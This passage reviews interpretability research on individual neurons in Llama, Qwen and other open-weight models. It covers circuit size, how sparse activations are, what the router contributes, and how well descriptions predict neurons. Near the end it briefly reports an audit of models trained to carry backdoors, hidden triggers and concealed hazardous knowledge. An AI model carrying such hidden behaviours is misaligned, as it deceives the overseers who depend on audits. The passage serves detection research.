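The groups match the ones from the Claude study, but this is less surprising because the researchers knew those groups when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. Some of the labels also fit loosely. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and the description of the "un" neuron doesn't suggest a city in Texas.

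Steering provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely next word. That word changed for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the most likely next word became the capital of another state. They chose the multiplier separately for each group, which gave every group several chances to produce an effect.

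The most demanding test used a single neuron and a set of 50 such questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 activates negatively on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By varying its strength between zero and twice the normal value, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the questions. Huang and colleagues had never managed to change an answer in the expected way by swapping one neuron in GPT-2, but their swaps had to insert a particular new fact, while this neuron only has to control whether the model takes the last step from the state to its capital.

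This circuit also shows why a neuron's average output doesn't fully describe its role. The neuron helps turn "Texas" into "Austin" in one question and another state into its capital in the next. A list of the words it promotes on average might include "capital", but wouldn't show which step of the reasoning depends on the neuron.

Arora and colleagues warn that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The Dallas question is about as simple as two-step reasoning gets, yet after the researchers had explained 23 neurons, 234 remained. Connections are even more numerous. On the grammar task, a circuit needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. So a circuit can be sparse, using only a tiny share of the model, and still not explain anything complex. The researchers say that the field needs principled ways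 to group neurons and better automatic descriptions of both neurons and groups, and they have since built an automated system to do this.

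## Qwen neurons and the claim that networks are already clean

The circuits found in Llama don't show how many of a model's neurons have a function that people can describe. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimated this for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He based the estimate on what he calls preliminary audits and counted the poles of each neuron separately.

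| Judgement | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

The share of whole neurons with a single job is probably lower. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs might be unrelated. That is still far above the 1.7 per cent that Cammarata's project at OpenAI reported for GPT-2 in 2023, but the two studies counted different things.

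### Where one job ends

Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the Titanic, but its weaker activations cover a looser group of related subjects, such as stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron appears to respond to a single subject only if one ignores these weaker activations.

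There is no standard threshold for deciding which activations an explanation should cover. Suppose a neuron's highest activation on a million tokens is 20, it exceeds 10 on 200 of them, and its 97th percentile is 2. A researcher who counts everything above half the maximum has 200 tokens to explain, perhaps all in passages about the Titanic. Lowering the threshold to the 97th percentile raises the total to 30,000, and many of those will be in passages about other ships. Cammarata is reluctant to fix one rule for all neurons because he thinks each neuron's own range of activations should be trusted.

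The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. The "iy" neuron that came to fire on "do it yourself" could be said to have one job with an offshoot, or two jobs. Cammarata doesn't think such choices matter much, and cares more about why things share a neuron. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. Those samples were small, and this standard is looser, since a pole with two related jobs also passes.

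Poor tools can make a neuron seem to respond to more unrelated things than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the text before each firing.

高 reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether "cleanliness" could become a formal benchmark. Cammarata replied that this wouldn't be hard, and suggested scoring networks by steering their activations, ablating parts of them and looking for blind spots. In the essay, though, he warns against optimising a single score or relying on it too heavily, and says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one. inneratom-ai, whose study of 23 models appeared in November, has promised a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

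### Switching off 92 per cent of the activations

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published a more technical companion to the essay in November. In it, Tigges and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The name means that it has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at any one token. The neurons in such a model are grouped into blocks called experts, and at each token a router scores the experts to choose the few that run. This model also has a shared expert that always runs. Ordinary models, in which every neuron runs, are called dense.

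In each layer, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. For example, a loss of 2.00 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

A percentage increase in loss can understate the harm done by removing so much. Bushnaq (2024) made this point about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Inserting one into a model raised the loss by a seemingly modest amount, yet left the model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. Part of the reason is that no model can predict text perfectly. If the lowest achievable loss were 1.70, a model at 2.00 could improve by only 0.30, and a rise of 0.058 would undo a noticeable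 part of its training. Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's capabilities as modest, and they also describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where the gate sum and the up sum are both negative. Such activations are usually small, so some weak ones may matter more for reasoning than the average loss suggests.

Ranking neurons by activation is a rough way to choose which to keep. Doubling a gated neuron's up weights and halving its output vector raises its rank but leaves the model's function unchanged. A neuron that never gets above 0.5 may miss the top 320 even on the text it responds to most. A better ranking might therefore remove even more neurons with the same effect on the model's performance. The experiment also doesn't show that a neuron's own weak activations are unimportant, because it compared different neurons at the same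 token rather than one neuron's activations across tokens.

The 92.2 per cent leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule when the shared expert's neurons are included. (This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 832 of 4,608 is 18 per cent.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, so the model can do without about 88 per cent of them at each token.

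### The same test on 23 models

Sparsity in one model could be a quirk of that model. The inneratom-ai study ran the test on 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9 per cent in every model and measured how many neurons each one needed at each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed was still about 20 times as high.

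| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results suggest that the 92.2 per cent figure from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is unusually favourable. The largest Gemma 3 model could lose only 78.5 per cent of its neurons for the same drop in performance. However, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of its neurons idle before any are removed, so the two percentages have different starting points.

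Whether the rising numbers count against Goodfire's claim depends on what "clean" means. According to 高, Cammarata told a reader that better-performing models tend to be easier to interpret. Each neuron in a large model could well be easier to describe while the whole computation becomes harder to follow, because 286,000 clear descriptions are too many for a person to read for one token. The study measured only how many neurons a model needs and didn't check whether any were readable.

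These numbers are also consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding of circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama. Those circuits only had to preserve the model's preference between two forms of a verb, while the remaining neurons here had to preserve nearly all of a model's predictions on general text.

The fixed budget may also be a less strict test for larger models. Bushnaq argues that the same change in output probably hides more damage in a more capable model, since a small part of its circuits may be enough for the most common predictions. If so, an equally strict test would allow larger models a smaller rise in loss. They would then need more neurons than the table shows, and the share of neurons needed would fall less as models grow.

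### How much the router contributes

Neurons in experts might look clean because of the text they receive. If a router sends one expert only numbers, every top example for every neuron in that expert will be a number, even if the neuron's weights would also make it fire on names and recipes. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and describes the router as a filter that limits each expert to a related group of tokens.

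The inneratom-ai study tested how much of the selectivity comes from this filtering. It called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens their router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness in those two models comes from grouping similar tokens together.

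inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire used. The result may not carry over, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on the token's identity than in the models it did check. Researchers also disagree about what generally determines routing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) contrasts studies in which experts take part in several subject areas with others that link routing to the token's identity.

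Someone who only wants to predict this model's behaviour may not need to know whether the router or the neuron does the sorting, because the neuron never runs on text that the router sends elsewhere. The distinction matters more for the general claim that neural networks are clean, because dense models have no router. Qwen3-32B is dense, so routing can't explain Cammarata's 90 per cent figure. He says dense and mixture-of-experts models gave roughly similar results, but the detailed experiments were on a mixture-of-experts model.

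### Grouping firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each firing of a neuron and how later neurons use the output. They then group firings that involve similar circuits, without first asking whether the texts that activate the neuron have similar meanings. They call each group a mode.

In an invented example, three earlier neurons respond to American states, capital letters and storms. The numbers are their contributions to a later neuron's activation.

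| Text | States | Capital letters | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ski trip to Colorado | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| An election in Colorado | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A tornado warning | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The first two texts have little in common apart from the state, but their rows are almost proportional, with a similarity of 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. The first and third rows have a similarity of only 0.06. Grouping the rows would give two modes, one for Colorado and one for tornadoes. The Qwen model has a real neuron like this, which responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare tornado mode.

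Most neurons in the study had only one mode, or had several but with one accounting for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Neurons with several important modes still had few enough to describe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This differs from claiming that most neurons respond to one kind of text. If the same earlier neurons drive Llama's "John" neuron on both of its prompts, the two firings would form one mode, but someone who defines polysemanticity by the text a neuron responds to would still call the neuron polysemantic. Counting modes by their causal effect also gives little weight to a rare second trigger, however unrelated it is. That is reasonable for explaining most of what a model does, but less so for finding a rare behaviour that someone is worried about.

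Finding few modes in neurons would mean more if random directions had many. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in this part of the work, but their summary gives no figure for them. The comparison matters because random directions have matched neurons before, when annotators looked for patterns in BERT's top examples. A random direction mixes the activations of many neurons, so many different circuits should drive it. If its firings still fell into one or two groups, the low number of modes would reflect the grouping method more than the neurons.

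### Predicting a neuron from its description

AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

A random passage is usually easy to rule out, since even a vague description of a Colorado neuron excludes a recipe. Passages about Utah, or about a person called Colorado, would be a harder test. OpenAI's scoring of GPT-2 neuron descriptions had the same weakness.

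Rare firing also limits how useful 95 per cent accuracy is in practice. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would select 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that don't. This would narrow the search about twentyfold, but nearly all the selected passages would be false alarms.

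The simulation test asks for more. A judge model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions could repair:

share recovered = (loss when ablated − loss when simulated) / (loss when ablated − lowest loss the method could reach)

The result was 73 per cent. In another invented example, ablating a neuron raises the loss on some passages from 2.00 to 2.10, and the method could at best lower it to 2.02. If the simulated activations lower it to 2.042, they reverse about 73 per cent of the increase that the method could reverse, but only 58 per cent of the total increase.

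This is better evidence than detection, because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and mistakes count for more where the model relies on the neuron. It resembles OpenAI's stricter ablation score.

### Strong firings and weak ones

The simulation result, the passages that models wrote to activate neurons, and Cammarata's figure of 97 per cent all concern only strong activations. The account of modes is mainly about activations with a large causal effect. The ablation experiment covers weak activations, but removing them doesn't show what they mean.

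Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by arguing that the model depends more on stronger firings and that these are easier to describe precisely. Oikarinen and Weng had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different and can't be reliably predicted from the highest.

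The two findings may be compatible, because "high" refers to a different range of activations in each. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a corpus of ten billion tokens, that is 300 million tokens at each end. Twenty top examples are a tiny fraction of those, and could easily account for almost none of the neuron's effect. A good description would then have to fit the whole 3 per cent, including activations much weaker than any on the list.

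Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. A neuron might be described as "three parts Titanic, one part other ships and half a part steam engines". Such a description would predict the neuron's weaker firings as well as its strong ones, without anyone having to decide how many functions the neuron has.

### Unfamiliar text

Another objection concerns the text that Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in a new situation. The post suggests checking whether we learn more from the explanation than from reading the prompt. Someone who knows that a prompt is about Colorado learns little from hearing that the Colorado neuron fired.

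testingthewaters wants to see results on several kinds of unusual text. One is a prompt that contains a newly invented pattern, such as observations from a small world with random hidden rules, from which the model must predict the next observation. Others are gibberish, "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks, and the system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training. The case of BERT's neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, is a good reason to take the objection seriously.

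No reply from Goodfire appears under this post or the one by inneratom-ai. The passages written to activate a neuron are a partial answer, because they are new text and the descriptions correctly predicted their effect. But a model prompted to activate a Colorado neuron will write about Colorado, so these passages don't show how the neuron behaves on gibberish or a jailbreak.

Shone and Dunlap provide a more relevant test on other open-weight models, which researchers had trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a hidden trigger. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron before this extra training. The new behaviours reused functions that neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the models. If extra training mostly reuses existing functions, descriptions based on ordinary text should remain useful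 for at least some unusual behaviour. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B outside its normal range. It added the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, once in each direction, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9 per cent), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

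These pushes were very large. The first attempt added a vector 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream after that layer, and the creators reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. They used a single question, and another AI model labelled the replies without a human check. When they repeated 580 of the clearest cases under slightly different computing conditions, 536 gave the same result. So most of those effects are repeatable, but an odd reply doesn't show what a neuron normally does. To learn that for neuron 271, one would also have to check whether it fires on text about smallpox, and whether an equally large push in a random direction produces personas just as often.
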